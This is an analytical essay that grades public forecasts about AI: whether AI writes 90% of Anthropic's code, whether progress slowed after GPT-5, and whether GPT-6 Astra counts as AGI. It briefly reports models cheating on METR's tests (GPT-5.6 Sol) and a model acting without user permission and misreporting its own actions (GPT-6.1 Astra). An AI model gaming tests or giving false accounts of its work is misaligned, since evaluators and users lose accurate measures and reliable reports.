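Later that month Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the claim in detail in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Greenblatt takes AI seriously, and puts the chance that misaligned AI systems take over the world within ten years at about 20%. He took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, which he called the charitable reading. He thought it looked substantially worse if it was about all professional software engineering.

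He then had to decide which code to count. His main measure was lines merged into a codebase that other employees might use or that Anthropic might deploy. He left out code that AI systems produce in bulk as training material, and probably scripts that someone runs once and throws away. But he counted code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, provided it was the kind human employees write.

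By that measure, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and around 90% on a minority of teams. If he included all code that was at all useful, such as one-off scripts, AI's share across the company was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though he warned that this was hard to measure and depended heavily on what was counted. He concluded that the forecast had not come true.

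The 50% figure is an outsider's estimate based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. Other people with inside knowledge disagreed with it. One Anthropic employee had claimed at a conference that the company-wide figure was 90%, which Greenblatt considered "straightforwardly false".

Greenblatt took "three to six months" to suggest that Amodei thought AI was as likely to reach 90% before four and a half months as after. On a reasonable definition, Greenblatt expected it to take two to three times as long as that midpoint, or 9 to 15 months, which meant between December 2025 and June 2026.

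Greenblatt was less troubled by the missed prediction than by Amodei's failure to admit it. Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his forecasts were coming true and AI was progressing quickly, and Greenblatt thought people shouldn't put much trust in his offhand statements about this. He asked Anthropic to publish the number in an official document and explain how it measured it.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

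In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months, and that the figure for the rest of the company was "pretty much 100%". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90%. For Claude Code's own code, the figure was about 90%. The article also cites a study in the journal *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The study covers only one programming language on one site, but it is the nearest thing to a measurement of code in general from that time.

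The following month, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the forecast "happened, at least at some places". He now described it as a forecast about "lines of code", which is a natural interpretation but not what he had said. He also said he had made it eight or nine months earlier, although it was eleven months old. That was probably a slip, but it would move the deadline from September to the end of 2025.

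The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved the forecast, planning to mock it a year later. When the year was up, its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) was much kinder than the press had been in September. It said that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI might well be generating 90% or more of new code by then, because people were using it to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. The post offers no data for this, and it tests the 90% claim at twelve months, six months after Amodei's deadline.

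Anthropic did not publish a figure with a definition until June 2026, when *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged in May 2026. A footnote contrasts this with the "90% or more" that Anthropic's leaders had claimed in public, which included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers its figure conservative because its system misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include some that other software generated automatically. If, hypothetically, Claude wrote 82% of merged lines and other software generated 9%, Claude's share of the lines written by either Claude or a person would be 82/91, or about 90%.

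The table shows whether AI's share had reached 90% on each reading.

| Denominator | September–October 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new code worldwide | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | No, about 50% | Probably not, 70–90% | Unknown | Unknown, but over 80% |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Unknown, but probably over 70% | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, by its leaders' estimate |
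| Code of some Anthropic teams | Yes, a minority | Yes, for Claude Code | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |

Only the first column of dates applies to the forecast as Amodei made it, and in that column it clearly came true only for some teams. The later columns show how late the forecast was under the other readings. For merged lines, even Greenblatt's 15 months may have been slightly too short.

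Anthropic says that Claude's share of merged lines was in the low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. If that figure and Greenblatt's are roughly comparable, the share rose from a few per cent to about half in eight months. Anyone who had expected AI to remain a minor contributor at Anthropic was therefore wrong too, and a believer could reasonably say that Amodei was right about the direction but much too optimistic about the speed. But Amodei shouldn't get full credit for the direction, because his forecast included a date.

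### A little over one bit

Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail, and guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, enough to slightly more than double the odds, if he had written down his own probabilities. He interpreted Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and therefore 35% to falling short. Suppose a doubter had given success 20% and failure 80%. The 20% is only an illustration, since Greenblatt didn't publish a number. The failure is then evidence for the doubter's view of

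log₂(0.80 / 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits

A reader who started at even odds between Amodei and the doubter would end up about 70% confident in the doubter. That moderate shift couldn't have been much bigger, because even a doubter who was certain the forecast would fail would have won only log₂(1 / 0.35), or about 1.5 bits. If the forecast had succeeded, Amodei would have won log₂(0.65 / 0.20), or about 1.7 bits, from the doubter who said 20%.

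All of this depends on Greenblatt's guess of 65%. "I think we'll be there" could also express 90% confidence. The same failure would then provide log₂(0.80 / 0.10), or 3 bits, of evidence for the doubter, and the reader would end up 89% confident in the doubter. Amodei gave a number for the share of code but not for his confidence, so it is unclear whether the failure is a modest embarrassment or a serious one.

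In March 2025, someone who doubted the prediction could easily have accepted a narrow reading of it, that a few teams at an AI company would soon have AI write 90% of their code. If both sides thought that about equally likely, its coming true is almost no evidence for either side.

Despite his criticism, Greenblatt praised Amodei for making the forecast. He worried that posts like his would teach company heads to make only vague predictions, which can't lead to embarrassing headlines six months later. He wanted to reward them for making many checkable predictions and for admitting when one fails. He thought this was especially important for Anthropic, which was then predicting enormously powerful AI within about 16 months, because nearer forecasts would let people see whether the company was on course before then. This seems right, but it works only if companies admit their failed predictions,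 and in this case no admission came.

### Why the share of code says little about productivity

Greenblatt suggested that future forecasts should cover something more meaningful, such as which engineering tasks AI can do alone or how much it speeds engineers up. A rising share of code doesn't measure either, mainly because people produce more code when AI makes it easier to write. "The denominator isn't fixed," a reader wrote in the comments on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

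Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day by hand. She then gets an AI tool and keeps writing her 100 lines, while the tool adds 900 lines a day for charts, tests and small scripts. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she still does all the work she did before. If the 900 lines are worth as much as 20 of her own, the value of her output has risen by 20%.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, which reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would be 1.6 times the 2024 total. The amount of handwritten code must be lower than that, because Claude's share was over 80% and some of the rest was generated automatically. But the figures don't show that people at Anthropic were writing less code than before.

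Lines of code also differ in how much work they take. Another commenter said that Claude wrote over 90% of his code but mostly acted as "a more heavily automated keyboard" and did something interesting on its own perhaps 10% of the time. A company could reach 90% by having AI write nine simple web applications while its engineers wrote the one valuable program by hand.

Patel raised the same problem with Amodei, pointing out that compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, in a sense already write all the lines of software. Amodei agreed and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He listed much harder ones, including AI doing 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish and companies needing 90% fewer engineers. The distinction is sensible, but in drawing it he conceded that the forecast he had defended for months wasn't about anything very important.

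Estimates of the actual gain at Anthropic vary widely. Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up the work by perhaps 15 to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's trial found. Greenblatt had guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of their code, while one of his readers would have been surprised by anything under four times. These estimates partly measure different things. If people still have to review the code and choose which experiments to run, an engineer can produce far more while the company as a whole speeds up only a little.

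## GPT-5 and the dispute over whether progress was slowing

On 10 March 2022, Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He has since declared the article vindicated more than once, most forcefully after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. Yet Epoch AI and METR, which both measure AI progress, placed GPT-5 on or near the existing trend. The two sides compared GPT-5 with different earlier models, used different measures, and disagreed about how much improvement was normal.

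### What Marcus predicted in 2022

Deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT and its rivals, trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had described "scaling laws", by which language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers add data and computing power. Marcus objected that these laws were only observations, which might stop holding, and that predicting words was a poor proxy for understanding them. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing research by DeepMind and others in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

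Marcus gave no date and no measure of returns, and his "perhaps", like Altman's "may", makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. On one reading, the forecast was already true when he made it. The scaling laws imply that each further gain of the same size takes more computing power than the last, which is what "diminishing returns" ordinarily means. On another, he meant that the big improvements were nearly over, which GPT-4 contradicted a year later. The title suggests the second reading, but the text also allows the first.

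Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pressed Marcus on this in 2022, pointing out that Marcus agreed each GPT model was better than the one before, yet couldn't name any kind of reasoning problem that no future version would solve. If one model solved 20% of such problems and the next 40%, Alexander asked, why shouldn't a later one reach 100%? Marcus had offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed too, so the bet couldn't have tested their disagreement.

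Alexander then made his own forecasts, with probabilities. He was 97% confident that before 2030 there would be a language model based on deep learning that was significantly better than the best of 2022, "by Gary Marcus' admission". This made Marcus the judge, and he had every reason to be strict. Marcus effectively agreed that the forecast had come true in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, a post from early 2025, where he acknowledged "one more huge advance" since his article.

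### How Marcus reread the article

In March 2024, Marcus graded the article himself in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He found it "right on the money", though he would have softened the title slightly. He marked most of its statements "still true" and several "pending/still true". But many of the statements described deep learning in 2022, such as the remark that its systems often made stupid errors, so marking them "still true" shows only that the problems had persisted. "Pending/still true" is also a generous grade for a forecast with no deadline.

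By early 2025, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Believers could count these as a new wave of progress in deep learning. Marcus counted them as support for his article, because developers had needed a technique beyond adding data and computing power. He also classed DeepSeek's R1 model as partly a hybrid of the kind he had recommended, since explicit rules checked some of its answers during training. That is a very loose use of "hybrid", because the rules don't do the reasoning.

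In the same post, he admitted that in 2022 he had been "agnostic" about how many more leaps there would be, and that he hadn't anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research might work. He noted that the article never said there would be exactly one more giant leap, but called that outcome "broadly consistent" with its warnings, which would also have been consistent with no leaps or with two.

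His stronger claim was that scaling alone would not produce AGI. He told Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, that this was what the article had been about, and it is one of the article's main arguments. He can fairly say that some industry leaders later moved towards his view. But someone could accept that claim and still expect very fast progress from scaling combined with other techniques.

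### Reactions to GPT-5

At the launch, Altman compared GPT-5 to a "legitimate PhD level expert in anything". In *GPT-5*, a post written within days, Marcus called it "just the latest incremental advance". He wrote that it was barely better than xAI's Grok 4 from the previous month, and worse on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5 also still struggled to follow the rules of chess. About 3,000 users had successfully petitioned to bring back an older model.

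Marcus was far from alone. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a Second Thoughts post drafted shortly before the launch, went out with no changes to its existing points. Its author took this as a sign of how uneventful the model was.

Some of the evidence was about OpenAI rather than AI in general. Marcus cited a prediction market in which OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. The odds could have fallen because GPT-5 was weaker than traders had expected or because a rival's model was very good.

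His comparison with earlier releases has a more basic flaw, because it ignores the time between models. He recalled that people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances over their predecessors, while GPT-5 barely improved on Grok 4. But GPT-5 came a month after Grok 4, whereas GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3. A fair comparison would have been between GPT-5 and GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier.

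OpenAI added to the confusion by naming the model GPT-5. It had already released several models stronger than GPT-4, so users had seen most of the improvement before GPT-5 came out. Marcus admitted that his worst mistake was thinking OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

### Two ways to measure progress

AI progress is hard to measure over several years because models soon score close to 100% on any given test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers then write a harder test, whose scores they can't compare with scores from the old one. Epoch and METR get around this in different ways.

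The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. It treats each model as having a capability C and each test as having a difficulty D, and fits them to the published results with a formula of this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, a measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have taken both easier and harder tests, the formula can place them all on the same scale, even if the oldest and newest models have no test in common. The size of a point is a convention. A model's score can shift as new results arrive, and Epoch has listed OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another.

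METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the models on the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve of each model's chance of success against the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50% or 80%. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so the horizon may overstate the length of messier jobs that a model can complete.

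A model's time horizon can vary greatly with the chosen success rate. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at the 50% level, with a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon at 80% was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Both figures came from the same test runs, and either side could have quoted the one it preferred.

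### One model, four rates of progress

The table shows the pace of progress up to GPT-5, based on Epoch's scores and METR's January 2026 table. OpenAI made all three earlier models, and o3 was its leading reasoning model in spring 2025.

| Measure | Baseline | From baseline to GPT-5 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | o3, April 2025 | 147.1 to 150.0 | About 9 points a year |
| Epoch's index | GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 to 150.0 | About 10 points a year |
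| Epoch's index | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 127.6 to 150.0 | About 17 points a year |
| METR's 50% horizon | o3, April 2025 | 121 to 214 minutes | Doubling in about 137 days |

For the first row, GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3 and scored 2.9 points higher, which is 2.9 × 365 / 113, or about 9 points a year. For the last row, going from 121 to 214 minutes is log₂(214 / 121), or about 0.82 doublings, so the doubling time is 113 / 0.82, or about 137 days.

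Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which puts the earlier rate at about 8 points a year. Measured from o3, progress was about 9 points a year, which is slow compared with the recent rate but normal compared with the earlier one. Measured from GPT-4 Turbo, progress was slightly faster than the recent rate.

No baseline is neutral. Starting from GPT-4 lowers the average because it includes the 13 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, when the index rose by only 1.8 points. Starting from GPT-4 Turbo leaves those months out. Starting from o3 makes the period so short that small errors in the scores matter. If o3's true score were one point lower, the pace would rise from 9 to almost 13 points a year. The same error in GPT-4's score would change the pace measured from GPT-4 by less than half a point a year.

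METR's results are similarly mixed. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 update, gives METR's original estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, with a note that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. At the seven-month rate, o3's 121 minutes would have grown to about 175 by the time of GPT-5. METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 was a doubling every 89 days, which would have meant about 292 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes, so it beat the older trend and fell short of the newer one. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20% and could change this comparison too.

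### Level, rate and change of rate

Much of the argument over GPT-5 mixed up three quantities. The level is how capable the best model is at a given date, such as 150.0 on Epoch's index. The rate is how fast the level is rising, such as 15 points a year. The change in rate is whether that rise is speeding up or slowing down, and measuring it requires rates from two periods.

A model can score above the trend while progress is slowing. A line that starts at GPT-4 Turbo and rises 15 points a year passes about 4 points below o3 and 2.5 points below GPT-5. The best model was therefore still above the line in August 2025, but by less than in April. Both "ahead of schedule" and "slowing down" were defensible descriptions of progress at that point.

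Believers confused these quantities too. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that people had spent the year worrying about a slowdown while models made astonishing advances. It cited a rise in the best time horizon from 41 minutes for o1 to 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about a fourfold increase in a year. That rapid progress is good evidence against the view that AI had stopped improving. But a doubling every seven months already means growth of about 3.3 times a year, so the figures show at most a slight acceleration.

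The choice of scale can also make steady progress look like acceleration. A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months rises by one hour in the first seven months, two in the next seven and four in the seven after that. Progress appears to speed up when measured in hours, but its rate is constant when measured in doublings. Epoch's index behaves more like the count of doublings. Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* gives Epoch's rule of thumb that five points on its index correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon.

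### The dispute in 2026

METR's measure became much less useful in 2026, just as the question of acceleration became more important. Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, reported in April that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the jump could have been partly noise. In June, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the many attempts in which the model cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable.

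Epoch's index was still usable in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which was 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the existing trend. By this measure, progress since GPT-5 had been fast and fairly steady.

In September, Amodei used the phrase "drastically faster" about the pace of progress in an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The phrase alone doesn't specify the baseline period or whose models count. Later that month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the pace had not kept increasing. He relied partly on OpenAI's records of its own research work, which showed that its models succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Based on Epoch's scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to handle tasks of about four hours. July's results in OpenAI's records were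 much the same as the average for January to July.

This is useful evidence about real work, but weaker evidence about the rate of progress. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas researchers at OpenAI choose which problems to give them. If better models get harder problems, the success rate could stay flat while the models improve. Naam acknowledged that the comparison was not like for like. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, he found a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI after adjustments and about nine minutes at Google.

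On 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic after 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for most of it.

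This is the best evidence so far for Amodei's claim, at least about his own company, and it states both a baseline and a measure. It also contradicted some believers' expectations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

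The result depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The evidence for a broader acceleration comes partly from models Anthropic hasn't released, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Naam could therefore be right about the models the public can test, while Amodei could also be right about what Anthropic has in-house.

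Few outsiders can check the internal figures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

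According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make nearly doubling it less remarkable. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR put the wider range for the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times. "Drastically faster" would be a fair description of a speed-up of 3 times, but not of 1.3.

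Not all the critics deny the acceleration. Naam accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but thinks much of this was the company catching up with its rivals. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also accept that AI progress has accelerated, but Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises their work as showing that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. These are diminishing returns in the ordinary economic sense, but progress can still break records if spending grows fast enough. Sceptics and believers could therefore both cite this work, because it describes progress that is getting faster and more expensive.

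Revenue is another possible measure, but it is also unclear what to count. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. Combined growth can rise even if no company speeds up, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. If OpenAI starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5 times a year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.2 times in the first year and 5.1 times in the second.

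### Which sceptical claims failed

The claim that GPT-5 marked the start of a general slowdown did badly. In August 2025, a sceptic could have made it testable by forecasting that the best score on Epoch's index would rise by less than 12 points by the end of September 2026. It rose by 17. The threshold of 12 was chosen afterwards, but any threshold up to 17 would have given the same result. The narrower claim that the index had risen more slowly than usual between o3 and GPT-5 is still true, but it was a poor guide to the following year.

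Marcus's judgement that GPT-5 was an incremental advance also holds if the comparison is with o3 or Grok 4. It was about one release, so nothing that happened in 2026 could have contradicted it.

Marcus's broader claims were harder to contradict. In *GPT-5* he explained that hitting a wall meant "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". Refuting that would require a model to improve on every dimension a critic might name, including ones named later. Marcus named several, such as hallucination, chess and visual reasoning, but he gave no error rate at which any of them would count as solved. His prediction of a wall could have been a good forecast if he had listed tests and a pass mark for each.

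"Pure scaling" is also hard to test, because AI companies have combined scaling with other techniques. If such a system ever reached general intelligence by a definition Marcus accepted, he could still say that scaling alone hadn't done it. He might be right, but the argument would then be about how much each technique had contributed. Alexander anticipated part of this in 2022, when he gave a 66% chance that the first system most people agree is AGI would not depend on a shift to the methods Marcus favours, and a 40% chance that it would need no further major shift of any kind.

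Another of Alexander's forecasts could settle part of the dispute. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. "Few" and "embarrassing" are vague, but he suggested a usable test: whether the model could beat a ten-year-old child on the same kind of question.

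## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that general intelligence has arrived

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that scored 167 on Epoch's index, also set off an argument about whether AGI had arrived, in which the two sides were mostly looking at the same test results. Within four days of its release on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia both said it had. Gary Marcus said it had not, but that Astra vindicated his own view of AI. A research firm announced that AGI had arrived by criteria it had written a year earlier.

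### The first four days

At the launch briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that in a couple of years, people might date the creation of AGI to about that time, adding, "I think it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

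In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had made no official declaration, and that Brockman was making a historical claim, not reporting a measurement. Someone could still check that claim by surveying AI researchers in September 2028 to see whether most of them date AGI to 2026. But Brockman proposed no survey, and because he said only that they "might", he would not be wrong if they chose another year.

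On 6 September Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that in the same post he said Astra had been trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia units and that another 400,000 processors would come into operation.

In 2023, Huang gave a more precise definition. According to HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit*, he described AGI as software that could pass tests approximating normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and expected it within five years. If he had named the tests, Astra's performance on them might have shown that his prediction came true two years early. Instead, in spring 2026, months before Astra's release, he said on a podcast that he thought AGI had already been achieved. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again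 declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he said the term didn't matter shortly before his September post.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He was right about the definitions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. There was plenty of evidence about Astra, but without a definition nobody could tell whether it showed that Astra was AGI.

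Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here or at least close. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman's description of the term but thought it mattered to OpenAI because the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

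Walsh also predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't, and said he would eat his hat if they didn't. A single example would prove him right, and he gave no deadline, so his forecast was about as safe as Brockman's.

### Astra and OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An Infobae opinion column separates this into two requirements, valuable work and autonomy.

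The column's evidence on work comes from GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025. Judges compare work by an AI system and an experienced professional on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking had won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons. That figure includes ties, and the assignments were complete and well specified, whereas in many jobs a large part of the work is deciding what the assignment should be. The result therefore doesn't establish that the system outperforms people at most work.

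Astra's own results were mixed. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs its own version of GDPval. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on that version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had. By then the firm had replaced human professionals with an AI model as the reference point for its scale, so the ranking couldn't show whether either model outperformed people.

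OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows. The second score doesn't suggest that most firms could leave Astra to work unsupervised. In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it sometimes acted without the user's permission and didn't always report properly what it had done. That was a different model, but autonomy was clearly still a weak point.

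The charter doesn't restrict "work" to work on a computer, and OpenAI showed nothing about nursing, cooking or building houses. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. There is therefore no fixed total against which to measure "most" such work. Still, on any ordinary reading, OpenAI had not shown that Astra met its charter's definition.

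Other definitions lead to different conclusions about whether AGI has arrived. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that, by some older definitions, it arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in 2023 that it had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how capable it is. He describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate.

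The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the term "AGI" to "the Bay Area" as a driving destination. The name tells a distant driver which way to go, but a driver who has arrived needs an address. When OpenAI wrote its charter, AI systems fell so far short of most definitions of AGI that the differences between the definitions hardly mattered. By September 2026, Astra met some definitions but not others, so whether "AGI has arrived" was true depended on which definition the speaker had in mind.

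### One model, two scores on the same day

Brockman's favourite piece of evidence was ARC-AGI-3, which he declared "saturated" on launch day. It is a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, rules and goal for themselves. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A system's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs, so 100% means solving the games as efficiently as people do.

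ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, each from a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, up from the previous record of 30.2%. This harness is the same for every company's models, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

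ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and over 60 with effort set to none. Hidden reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and Astra presumably also benefited from having more of the game's history available.

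Live Science reports that OpenAI gave the score as 98.6% in a draft for journalists and later as 99.9% on its website. Two Stanford researchers attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the best score. The difference may have a simpler explanation, since ARC Prize's results include both numbers, one at maximum effort and the other at high effort.

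Which harness is better depends on the purpose. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on it. Astra fell well short of doing so. But human players remember more than their notes between moves, so a believer can reasonably call the Provider Adapter the fairer comparison with people. Anyone who had predicted that AI would "solve ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" without naming a harness could have claimed success, and a critic could have denied it just as easily.

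ARC Prize was impressed that Astra, on the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the test launched, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and it now reported that Astra had surpassed human parity on that measure. But it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

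It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its standard later. But this also means the test could never confirm AGI. A low score would show that people could still do something AI couldn't, and a high score would mean only that AI had closed that particular gap.

### Forrester's criteria from 2025

Unlike Huang, the research firm Forrester had defined AGI. In August 2025 it described AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, starting with "competent" AGI between 2026 and 2030. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester scored Astra against these criteria and declared that the first stage had begun.

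Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria a year in advance, but its scoring was generous. It put Astra "just barely" over the threshold for two of the three abilities, tool-building and learning, and called the third, collaboration, "the thin leg". What Astra learned also disappeared at the end of each session. The post didn't score the ability to carry out related tasks over several days, which is part of Forrester's first stage.

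According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote its own Python libraries during play in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which gave it a sandbox where it could run code. Its 62.7% score came from a different experiment, but Forrester wrote as if both had happened in one run.

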